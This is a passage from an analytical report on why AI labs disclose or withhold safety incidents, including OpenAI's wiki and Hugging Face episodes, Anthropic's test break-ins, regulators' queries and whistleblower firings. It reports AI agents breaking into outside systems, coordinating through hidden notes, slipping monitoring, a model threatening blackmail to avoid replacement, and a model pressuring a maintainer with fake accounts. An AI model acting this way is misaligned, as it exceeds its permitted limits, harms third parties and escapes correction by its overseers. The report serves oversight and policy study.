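OpenAI was unusually frank about the Hugging Face incident. In its first statement on July 21, OpenAI (2026) called the incident "unprecedented", and a week later it added that agents had used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on other services. In August it wrote that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". Defense lawyers usually try to keep such sentences out of print, because this one comes close to admitting that the company had notice of the problem. Marcus Hutchins, a security expert quoted in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, thought marketing staff had written the July announcement,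 and said that people who had committed felony hacking would have had lawyers write it.

But OpenAI could hardly have kept this incident secret. Hugging Face had already announced the break-in and, according to the letter that state attorneys general sent OpenAI in August, reported it to the FBI. In the hypothetical calculation earlier, a company is no longer better off staying silent once a hidden finding has a 75 percent chance of surfacing, and here the chance was close to 100 percent. The wiki looked far less likely to attract attention. In both cases, OpenAI acted as the calculation predicts for a company that considers only its own costs.

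OpenAI attributed the difference to the incidents' severity and type. In a statement on September 5, it said it had historically "treated misalignment largely as a research question" and that it reports such findings in research publications and system cards. The Hugging Face incident was a security breach with a victim, so it went through the ordinary process for security incidents. The company saw the wiki incident as another case of behavior it had already described in research. On this account, the decision may have depended on which team received the finding, since researchers publish general results months later and have no routine reason to contact a regulator.

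The company's two public updates that summer fit either explanation. On July 28, OpenAI said it had not identified other activity "at the level of severity or scale" of the Hugging Face break-in, which would have been true even if everyone in the company had known about the wiki. On August 26, it described agents that left notes in outside systems and used them to collaborate, and gave an example that it called hypothetical but "highly representative". Readers learned about the type of behavior but not that it had happened on a real website. Stan (2026) argued in *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout* that OpenAI was publishing categories of risk while withholding instances. This fairly describes the two updates, though the company also volunteered specific instances, including the four accounts.

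Anthropic's conduct is evidence against the calculation. It began reviewing its test records on July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement, and disclosed three break-ins on July 30. *Anthropic says its AI models hacked into three organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026) reported that the company searched more than 141,000 test runs for signs that models had reached the internet. Nobody had publicly linked the break-ins to Anthropic, and the earliest dated from April, so the company could have tried to stay silent. But it had to warn the three organizations, any of which could then have gone public, and OpenAI's announcement had made disclosure look normal. The case at least shows that a lab will sometimes report a serious incident that outsiders haven't found.

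### The dispute over OpenAI's lawyers

Reuters first reported the wiki story on September 4, and The Jerusalem Post ran the same article under the headline *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked German website, company reveals*. OpenAI disputes much of it.

| Point | Reuters' sources | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Did lawyers limit the investigation? | Four people said legal advisers were among those who resisted widening it | "Claims that our legal team discouraged investigation of the incident are false" |
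| Why did OpenAI not disclose the wiki posts? | Two people said officials kept them quiet while dealing with the Hugging Face fallout | It treated them as misalignment research, like cases it had already shared |
| Did the wiki belong with Hugging Face? | It was part of a broader pattern that some OpenAI investigators wanted to examine | It was unrelated and would not have belonged in a report on Hugging Face |

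OpenAI's spokesperson also said the company couldn't respond meaningfully to a report that Reuters and the researchers had declined to show it. Gizmodo noted that this reply was weak. Reuters' sources said OpenAI had known about the incident for weeks, so the company lacked only the researchers' text.

OpenAI's denial doesn't exactly contradict the allegation. Reuters' sources said that legal advisers resisted *widening* an investigation, while OpenAI denied that its legal team discouraged investigation of "the incident". Both statements would be literally true if a lawyer supported a thorough inquiry into the Hugging Face incident but objected to adding every other strange episode since May. "Legal advisers" could also include outside counsel, while "our legal team" might not. OpenAI may simply mean that the sources are wrong, but its wording doesn't rule out the narrower version of their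 claim.

All four sources are anonymous, and readers can't tell whether they heard the advice directly or from colleagues. They named lawyers as one of several groups that resisted, but didn't explain the lawyers' view. A company in a crisis can have good reasons to keep an inquiry narrow, such as finishing it before the next test begins, but it can also have defensive ones. Once state attorneys general had told OpenAI to preserve its records, each new internal report about an earlier incident could become evidence that the company had known about the problem.

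If the sources are right, the lawyers limited what the company tried to learn, before anyone had to decide what to tell a government. That is earlier than in the usual version of the chilling-effect claim. It would support premise 3 more strongly than premise 4, since an investigation that never happens produces no finding to report or withhold.

OpenAI also limited what outsiders could examine. It let METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations, study how the models had behaved, but Casar complained that they had only six days of supervised access and could cover only June 26 to July 13. The wiki posts had ended on June 22, before that period began. The start date has an innocent explanation, because OpenAI's timeline has agents gaining administrator access to the internal system that day. But the outsiders couldn't look into the events of May, and METR listed whether the incident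 was part of a broader pattern as an open question. OpenAI investigators had wanted to answer the same question, according to Reuters' sources.

### What OpenAI told the European Union

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the EU's AI Office, according to Euractiv. It may have done so before announcing the break-in publicly. *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* quotes a Commission official telling reporters on July 31 that both companies had informed the Commission "bilaterally before they become public". OpenAI traced the attack on July 20 and announced it on July 21, so it would have had about a day to inform the Commission first. Better-known outlets support the claim that OpenAI reported the break-in, but not this timing.

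News organizations disagree about whether OpenAI also reported the wiki posts. On September 7, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said, in answer to questions about the wiki, that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* took this to mean a report on the wiki, and added that the Commission would not disclose when it received the report. Euractiv wrote on September 18 that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face incident but not the wiki. Regnier's statement, as The Brussels Times reported it, could refer to either incident.

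Euractiv's version is probably the better one, because it came later and distinguished among the three incidents. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report on RubyGems, although the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. If OpenAI did file a report on the wiki, a date in June or July would show that a regulator knew before the public did, whereas after September 4 the Commission could already have read the same information in the news.

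Whether EU law required any of these reports is disputed. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable, while MLex (2026) describes doubts about an exemption for models still in testing. OpenAI had said that the main model behind the attack was an internal prototype never meant for release, which would have given it an argument for not reporting. A second model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was not an internal prototype, which weakened that argument. A company committed to minimal disclosure might still have used it, so the dispute makes OpenAI's report stronger evidence that it was willing to disclose.

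Whether the wiki incident counts as hacking could also affect how regulators treat it, because the EU code's five-day deadline applies only to serious cybersecurity breaches. Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher at King's College London, thought the agents' efforts to tamper with the site amounted to attempted hacking. OpenAI disputed this, according to Geo News' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026).

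On September 16, OpenAI disclosed further cases of misalignment and announced an internal framework meant to speed up its incident reports, according to Euractiv. The announcement came twelve days after the researchers published the wiki posts. The framework is voluntary, so the company still decides which cases qualify.

### Letters from Congress

The best place to look for regulatory defense is in the companies' answers to questions from government. On August 10, Representative Casar (2026) and 28 other House members sent OpenAI 23 questions, many with several parts, and asked it to publish its logs of the Hugging Face incident. Casar (2026) and 21 colleagues sent Anthropic a parallel letter with 17 questions. Both groups asked how often a model had acted outside its authorized limits in the past year and how many of those events the company had disclosed to any government body.

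Anthropic replied on August 24 and OpenAI on August 31. On September 2, Casar told both companies that their answers were insufficient and listed what was missing. Casar (2026) wrote that Anthropic had failed to answer most questions fully. The table is based on OpenAI's published account and Casar's two lists, which reflect his dissatisfaction with the answers.

| Request | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
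| Timeline of the incidents | Mostly answered, through published reports | Partly answered |
| Release of the logs | Declined | Declined |
| Unauthorized internet access in earlier tests | Narrowed: mentioned activity in May and June, with no count | Narrowed: reported three incidents in 141,006 runs, without saying which period, models and tests these covered |
| Times in the past year that a model exceeded its limits, and how many a government heard about | Not answered | Not answered |
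| The instructions given to the models | Narrowed: published reports described them but did not reproduce them | Not answered |
| Whether it had told any government agency about the incident | Named none | Did not explain its rules for telling governments |
| Cases in which monitoring had been disconnected | Not answered | Not on Casar's list |
| A guarantee that nothing similar will happen | Not answered | Not answered |

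OpenAI's reply fits the usual description of regulatory defense in some ways. It relied heavily on material that was already public, including a conference talk and the company's August 26 post, which is safe because it gives plaintiffs no new statement to quote. It also mentioned earlier events in a footnote without describing or counting them. The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) reported that OpenAI told the members about its work on systems to stop a misbehaving model automatically, although the company had already announced this too.

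Casar's letter asked OpenAI to describe each case in which, according to Reuters, monitoring systems had been disconnected during earlier tests. Six days earlier, state attorneys general had cited the same reporting as proof that the company was "on notice of the risks". That made the question, which OpenAI left unanswered, especially risky to answer. Confirming the report would have helped the states, and denying it would have been risky unless the company was certain. Casar noted that no OpenAI document had described, confirmed or denied those cases.

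OpenAI's silence on government reports is more puzzling. Casar had asked whether any agency knew, and according to Casar, the reply named none. If OpenAI had told the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident before announcing it, as the Commission official reportedly said, it could have named that office. The omission may have been an oversight. It is also consistent with a lawyer's reluctance to volunteer a detail that invites follow-up questions, such as why OpenAI had told a European regulator and which US agencies it had not told.

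The AI Office doesn't publish incident reports, but Casar published both companies' replies with his press release, *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), so anything OpenAI told the House would reach plaintiffs' lawyers at once. Casar and his co-signers were also in the minority party and couldn't issue a subpoena, so a company could avoid that legal exposure by not answering and risk only criticism.

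Some of the questions were hard to answer for legitimate reasons. Counting every occasion in a year when a model exceeded its permissions would have taken a large search, and OpenAI had three weeks. No responsible engineer could guarantee that nothing like this would happen again. But neither lab answered the question most relevant to governments, which was how many events it had disclosed to officials. If the number was close to zero, the answer would have embarrassed them whether or not a lawyer advised against giving it.

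Anthropic also argued over definitions, classifying its three incidents as failures of the test setup and operations rather than of alignment, because the models had believed that the internet access was simulated. House members asked what evidence supported this besides the models' own stated reasoning. The classification may be right, since the models had been told they had no internet access and a misconfiguration had connected them. But it also makes the incidents sound like a contractor's mistake. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic has since promised a deeper analysis, and it has agreed to an independent review by METR.

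Two senators also questioned OpenAI. On September 9, Senator Blumenthal (2026), a Democrat, asked when it learned about the wiki and other sites that agents might have used, why it had not disclosed them, and whether it had restricted METR and Redwood's access. He quoted an OpenAI employee who had told Time magazine that "related incidents have been happening for a while", and requested a list of them by September 24. Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, had opened an investigation and given OpenAI until October 1 to answer 16 questions. According to Deccan Chronicle, Hawley accused OpenAI of having "redacted many important details" and called the company "reckless" for continuing tests after it detected rogue behavior. OpenAI told CyberScoop that it had investigated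 extensively and published a detailed report.

### Answers under legal pressure

OpenAI was more forthcoming with officials who could compel an answer. In August, when members of Congress asked without a subpoena, it gave Casar no count of its models' unauthorized escapes. By November, California's attorney general, who had subpoena power, had obtained the figure of more than 80 losses of control mentioned earlier. The two requests may not have covered the same events, and the company may not have had a count in August, but the sequence is what premise 4 predicts. Because California then quoted the number in its lawsuit, other labs' lawyers have an example to cite when advising clients against counting incidents.

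Europe has also moved from voluntary reports toward compulsory questions. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on October 14 that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of that story, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office had judged the documents the two labs volunteered to be insufficient. It asked about security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. Under the AI Act, companies can be fined for ignoring a formal request or giving misleading answers, so lawyers will review the replies closely, which may make them more accurate but less candid.

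### How much lawyers decided, and how to find out

The incidents support a limited version of premise 4. OpenAI told officials about the break-in that was already public, and probably did not tell them about the wiki until researchers had done so. It told Congress less than it later told California. But nobody has shown that a lawyer made any of these decisions. The same silence could have come from engineers who saw the wiki as a research curiosity, executives overwhelmed by the Hugging Face fallout, or a communications team worried about the launch of a new model. Four anonymous people have said that legal advisers resisted a wider inquiry, and the company has denied a very similar claim.

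The candid August post counts against the strongest version of premise 3, that lawyers control everything a lab says. In it, OpenAI made admissions that its opponents now quote in court. Either its lawyers were overruled, or they decided that being open about a famous incident would do less harm than appearing to hide it. Defense lawyers sometimes give that advice, as earlier examples showed.

Several documents could settle what happened:

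- OpenAI's incident report to the AI Office, with its date, would show whether the company reported the wiki before outsiders found it.
- Internal messages from June 21 to September 4 would show who classified the posts as research, and whether anyone proposed telling a government.
- The terms OpenAI set for METR and Redwood, and any drafts of them, would show who chose the June 26 starting date and why.
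- The records of the board's Safety and Security Committee would show when directors learned about the wiki. Blumenthal has asked when OpenAI told the committee about the breaches.
- OpenAI's answers to Blumenthal and Hawley, if it sent any, would show whether a committee chair gets more than a House member in the minority.

Privilege would probably cover the lawyers' advice, but not the fact that they gave it. In US lawsuits, a company that withholds documents as privileged normally has to list them with their dates, authors, recipients and general subjects. Such a list from the state cases could show whether lawyers were discussing the scope of the investigation in July and August. Investigators could also take sworn testimony from the people who wanted a wider investigation about what they proposed, who turned it down and what reason they were given. OpenAI could still object to any question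 about legal advice, and judges in the Meta litigation have disagreed about how far such objections reach.

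## Other reasons AI labs stay silent, and why they sometimes speak

A lab can keep a safety finding quiet for reasons unrelated to lawsuits, which makes premise 4 hard to test. Most of these reasons lead the lab to withhold the finding from the public, but they differ in whom it would still tell. A lab protecting trade secrets loses little by briefing an agency that can keep them confidential, whereas a lab that fears penalties would avoid that agency most of all. The table shows how a lab would likely behave if it had only one reason for silence.

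| Reason for silence | Public | Rival labs | Evaluator sworn to secrecy | Government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal caution | Silent | Silent | Reluctant | Silent unless the law requires a report |
| Commercial secrecy | Silent | Silent | Candid | Candid if the agency keeps secrets |
| Reputation | Silent | Silent | Mostly candid | Candid in private |
| Security | Silent | Candid if they can help | Candid | Candid |
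| Antitrust fear | Candid, except about joint plans | Silent | Candid | Candid |
| No agreed standard | Uneven | Uneven | Uneven | Uneven |

### Trade secrets and the effort of writing up

The best evidence for commercial secrecy comes from Anthropic's dealings with METR, the nonprofit evaluator that also studied the Hugging Face break-in. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

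METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so readers can't check most of the reasoning. Anthropic told the evaluators it wanted to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

A plaintiff can subpoena an evaluator, so a lab that feared lawsuits above all would have kept this evidence from METR as well. But a company's rate of progress doesn't prove that its product is dangerous, so plaintiffs would have much less use for it than for the log of a model's escape. The redactions therefore show much more about how Anthropic protects its trade secrets than about how it handles incriminating findings.

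Trade secrets don't explain every difference between what Anthropic published and what it showed METR. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in private, where its central estimate was just below two and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. A competitor would learn almost nothing more from "about two" than from "less than two", so Anthropic probably had another reason for the firmer public wording, such as a wish to avoid alarming people.

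Some findings stay private because nobody has time to write them up. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI engineer, wrote in July 2025 that the company had not published much of its safety work. Publication rules add to the effort. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had put a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and that staff had to convince several colleagues before publishing. These obstacles may explain why a lab publishes few papers, but they are a poor excuse for not telling an official about a finding, which takes only a short email.

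### Reputation

Labs that disclose failures or warn about risks can face political backlash. Anthropic voluntarily disclosed in July that its models had broken into three organizations. House Democrats then pushed for its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify under oath alongside OpenAI's Sam Altman, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *House Democrats demand OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs testify on AI hacking incidents*. In October, as Anthropic prepared to go public, Senator Bernie Moreno accused Amodei of an "alarmist approach" and called his comments "panic-inducing," according to Stan (2026) in *‘Panic-inducing’*.

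Strauss, Moure and colleagues argue in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) that labs have economic and reputational reasons to play down the risks of products already on sale. They examined 1,178 safety and reliability papers that five AI companies and six universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. Only 4 percent of the companies' papers dealt with high-stakes topics such as persuasion, medical use or the legal risks of hallucination. But the figure for universities, which have no product to protect, was only 6 percent. Most of the shortage of such research must therefore have some other cause, perhaps that outsiders lack the data and academics get little credit for these studies.

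If labs stay silent to protect their reputations, they should be more open with a regulator that keeps reports confidential. OpenAI's behavior in 2026 fits this fairly well. It reported the Hugging Face break-in to the EU's AI Office in confidence but gave thin answers to Representative Casar, who published them. Legal caution explains the thin answers equally well, but it doesn't explain the report to the AI Office, which can fine the company.

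### Security and the cryptography findings

Publishing a safety finding can be dangerous, for example if it describes how to make a model help with a biological weapon. A lab that stays silent for this reason should be eager to tell a government, because officials can warn potential victims and fix weaknesses.

Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government that their models had found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps communications and payments secret. The New York Times reported in early December 2026, according to a summary on Digg, that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause this research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies announced no pause in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on December 5. They wrote that they had restricted access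 to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They also say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued that month for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs. If she is right, secrecy does little more than allow time for repairs.

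The cryptography case shows that labs can find an official to tell when they want to. It is an easy case for their lawyers, though, because a flaw in someone else's encryption is not evidence that the lab's own product is defective. The government's reaction may discourage future reports. Two companies volunteered a finding and, according to the Times, officials responded by asking them to stop the work that produced it.

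### Antitrust

Antitrust law gives labs a reason to avoid discussing safety with each other. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). The suit may fail, since executives can hold the same opinion without having made an agreement. But a lawyer who reads it will tell executives to be careful about what they endorse in public.

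Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one. The argument for a waiver is that even a weak suit is expensive to defend, and plaintiffs who win an antitrust case can collect three times their losses. The usual objection is that competitors could use safety as an excuse to delay products or keep prices up. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would probably be enough for labs to exchange test results, which rarely affects prices. An agreement to slow down is a harder case, because it would restrict what customers can buy.

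Fear of antitrust law is a kind of legal caution, but it can't explain why labs withhold safety findings from governments. A lab that reports its own finding to an agency isn't making an agreement with a competitor, and US courts generally protect companies that petition the government, even jointly. An antitrust waiver would therefore help labs warn one another, but it wouldn't help them report to officials.

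### No agreed standard

OpenAI said it did not report its agents' posts on a German wiki because nobody had settled which kinds of misalignment a lab should report. If that is the main obstacle, different teams will probably treat similar findings differently, and labs will probably report more once a standard exists. The voluntary federal practices on control incidents can test this because they define what to report. A lab held back by confusion would start reporting, while a lab following cautious lawyers would read the definition narrowly or ignore it. The number of reports the agencies receive over the next year should help show whether confusion or legal caution is the main obstacle.

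### Damaging findings that labs publish

Labs publish some findings that legal caution alone would lead them to withhold. In May 2025, Anthropic's system card for its Claude 4 models described a test in which a company appeared to be about to replace Claude Opus 4, and the model often threatened to reveal an engineer's affair to prevent this. Many news stories followed, few of them favorable. Anthropic and OpenAI continued to publish such results, although every system card gives future plaintiffs a dated record of what the company knew.

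A lawyer could defend disclosing safety findings, since timely warnings can help a company in court. California also now requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments, though the blackmail test predates that law.

Anthropic's account of a test in Britain is a more recent example. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute was testing Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and with its cyber safeguards turned off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute found that no harm resulted and published its own investigation in October. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

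Anthropic could not have hidden this from the British government, whose own staff ran the test, so its decision to publish is weak evidence of whether it would report a finding that only it knew. The wording is better evidence. Anthropic had blamed its three earlier break-ins on the test setup, and a defense lawyer would have seen an even better opportunity to do so here, but Anthropic blamed the model's behavior.

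### What outside evaluators can see and say

Labs also give outsiders access to material that they won't publish. The main terms in 2026 were:

| Arrangement | Access | The company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, February–March | Each company's most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning | It approved which non-public evidence METR could use, with no editorial control |
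| METR at Anthropic, August–October | Interviews and internal data | It could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors, from November | An agreed scope for each assessor | It can redact confidential information and request delays |

Redactions have usually been modest. METR (2026) read an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage its developers' work. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR had access to five passages that Anthropic had cut from a public risk report. After OpenAI reviewed METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, METR removed longer extracts of the model's reasoning and details of a checklist. Sato, a METR employee, said these cuts did not affect the evaluation's conclusions or tone. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026),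 METR wrote that, except where noted, the four companies had redacted nothing further that was important to its conclusions. According to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, METR also wrote a private report for each company.

Anthropic widened this access on October 15. It explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive, so it would give evaluators deep access and let them publish their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees received company equipment and workspace. Anthropic can't veto their reports, as Boero (2026) noted in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require what it calls narrow redactions. Three weeks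 later METR published the assessment that lacked most of its best evidence, so a narrow right to redact can still remove a great deal. Readers found out because METR had the right to disclose the redactions.

OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which it described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. A right to request delays could matter more than redaction if a finding is urgent, because a warning is much less useful after the model's release.

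Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time, and METR itself acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors governments place in banks, but Gyges objects that METR has no comparable authority. The comparison also fails on legal privilege. Congress protected privilege when banks share documents with their regulators, but that protection doesn't extend to labs and evaluators, so METR is likely to see engineers' logs but not lawyers' reports.

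Even so, this access counts against the strongest version of premise 4. A lab that let its lawyers minimize every disclosure would not give outsiders unredacted risk reports that a court could later order those outsiders to hand over. The access is weaker evidence about disclosure to governments, because METR, unlike a government, cannot fine a lab.

### Why they bother

Some people at the labs believe the public should know about the risks. The Next Web reported that more than 1,100 lab employees had signed a petition that Senator Bernie Sanders cited when he urged the companies to pause development. A lab acting on conviction should disclose findings that nobody else was about to discover, and Anthropic's three break-ins are the closest example.

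Conviction also affects hiring. Safety researchers move easily between labs, evaluators and governments. OpenAI dismissed three researchers in October, one of whom had come from Anthropic, one from the UK AI Security Institute and one from Apollo Research. A company that buried its safety results would probably struggle to hire safety researchers, though the evidence that this motivates disclosure is only circumstantial.

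The motive of influencing the rules is easier to document. In September Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators and proposed that every leading lab do the same, and the White House accord that Anthropic signed that month included a similar pledge. A practice that a company adopts early has a good chance of becoming law. Gyges says the arrangement looks like an attempt to avoid real oversight. Either way, a lab that wants to influence the rules will prefer disclosures that show it acting responsibly, and has less reason to volunteer those that show it failing.

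Fear of exposure gives even a lab with no such ambitions a reason to disclose. In the invented calculation earlier, silence became more expensive as the chance that a finding would surface rose, and any employee who knows of the finding can raise that chance. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic and warned that AI could escape human control. BNN Bloomberg's *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) reported that lawmakers were calling for new rules within days. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reported that the speaker of New York's city council then invited him to testify and urged other AI whistleblowers to come forward.

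### What employees may say, and to whom

Companies have tried to control this risk by contract. In May 2024 the public learned that OpenAI was pressing departing employees to sign broad nondisclosure and nondisparagement agreements or lose shares they had already earned. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) explains that the terms would have barred former staff indefinitely from criticizing the company, even based on public facts. OpenAI apologized and promised not to enforce them.

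The dispute led to wider demands. In June 2024 more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for a "right to warn" and better whistleblower protection (Axios, *OpenAI insiders' call*, 2024). That summer Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to OpenAI about whether it was silencing staff (Press Herald, 2024). Stephen Kohn, a lawyer for OpenAI whistleblowers, told The Washington Post that the senators' requests were not enough to end the chilling effect (Whistleblowers Blog).

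The employees had found a gap in the law. California's general whistleblower statute protects people who report violations of law, and releasing a dangerous model may not violate any. Since January 2026, SB 53 has protected employees who report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety arising from a catastrophic risk, but only if their job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. To be protected, they must report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with power over the problem. New York's general whistleblower law already covers reports of substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety.

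A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would extend similar protection nationwide. Grassley introduced it in the Senate in 2025 with support from both parties. Bullock and Arnold write that it would protect reports of "substantial and specific" dangers even when the company had broken no law, and would make any contract that waived this right unenforceable. It would not protect disclosures to journalists or watchdog groups, and it probably would not protect reports of highly speculative future harms. As evidence that whistleblowers are useful, Bullock and Arnold note that the Securities and Exchange Commission has awarded more than $2.2 billion to over 444 of them since 2012. But the commission pays for tips, so its record doesn't show how many people would come forward if they were offered only protection.

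OpenAI's rules now go further than its 2024 contracts in allowing staff to report concerns. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) says staff are "always free to report concerns to an outside authority" without telling the company first, and names Congress and the California attorney general's hotline. It also lists unauthorized disclosure to third parties and the use of unapproved communication channels as misconduct. An employee could therefore lose their job for giving a nonprofit a safety finding that the policy protects their right to report to the attorney general.

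### The October dismissals

That distinction mattered when OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni at the start of October 2026. Korbak had been METR's technical contact in the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), the company reportedly checked their personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research.

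OpenAI said publicly that the three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It denies firing them for raising safety concerns. The company also responded in an internal memo, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026).

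Korbak, Wang and Balesni dispute the charge. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they wrote that they did not believe they had dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required, and that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation. Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, and Wang had opened an executive's email by accident and reported it within minutes. They warned that colleagues were now afraid to speak, because "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is".

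Nobody outside the company can yet judge who is right. Disappearing messages are a problem for a company that state attorneys general have told to preserve its records, so a lawyer could object to them without wanting to hide anything. But whatever the reason, other staff may learn to avoid informal conversations with evaluators. The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext for dropping METR, but its November agreements suggest it has not.

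On October 29, Casar and 19 other House Democrats asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. Constantin reports that they asked for answers by November 13 to 11 sets of questions, including what the three had shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. Their letter also cited a New York Times report that, months before the Hugging Face break-in, two employees had told executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. According to the report, executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time.

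OpenAI's August 31 reply to Casar did not mention those warnings. The omission is consistent with regulatory defense, since a warning that executives received and set aside is strong evidence that a company had notice of a risk. The omission kept the warnings from Congress for less than two months.

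## How liability affects the reporting of drug and device harms

US law has long required makers of drugs and medical devices to tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when patients come to harm. For millions of cases, researchers can compare the date a company learned of a harm with the date it told the FDA. Few AI incidents let outsiders compare what a lab knew with what it told officials. Drug and device makers face the same discovery rules as AI labs and get sued far more often, so any chilling effect on reporting should be easier to find among them.

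The evidence that liability affects reporting is mixed. Doctors don't report most side effects, mainly because reporting takes effort and they aren't sure what caused the problem. Companies file roughly a tenth of their urgent drug reports late, and some have withheld data, but researchers haven't separated fear of lawsuits from other motives. The best-supported link runs from reports to lawsuits, and it appears only for reports that the FDA published.

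### From a patient's complaint to a public database

An adverse event is harm to a patient that follows use of a drug or device, whether or not the product caused it. Suppose a patient who has just started a new pill goes into hospital with severe liver damage, and the doctor suspects the pill. The doctor can tell the FDA, tell the manufacturer, or do nothing. Reporting is voluntary for patients and medical professionals, as Tippett and Chen (2020) explain in *Does Attorney Advertising Stimulate Adverse Event Reporting?*

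The federal rule in eCFR's *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences* requires a drug manufacturer to review safety information it receives "from any source", including foreign doctors, medical journals and its own studies. If an event is both serious and unexpected, the company must report it within 15 calendar days.

Serious events include deaths, immediate threats to life, hospital stays, lasting disabilities and birth defects. An event is unexpected if the drug's label doesn't list it, or lists only a milder or vaguer version. For example, if the pill's label mentions only raised liver enzymes, the death of a patient's liver tissue is unexpected.

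The company must report the harm even if it doesn't believe the pill was responsible. It then investigates and sends any new information within another 15 days. Less urgent events go into periodic reports, which are quarterly for three years after approval and annual after that. If the harm appears in a study of a drug already on sale, the 15-day deadline applies only if the company concludes there is a reasonable possibility that the drug caused it.

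Device makers work under a separate rule, which eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?* sets out.

| | Drugs | Devices |
|---|---|---|
| What the manufacturer must report urgently | Events that are serious and unexpected | Deaths and serious injuries that the device may have caused or contributed to, and some malfunctions |
| Deadline | 15 calendar days | 30 calendar days, or 5 working days if officials need to act to prevent substantial harm |
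| Main public database | FAERS | MAUDE |

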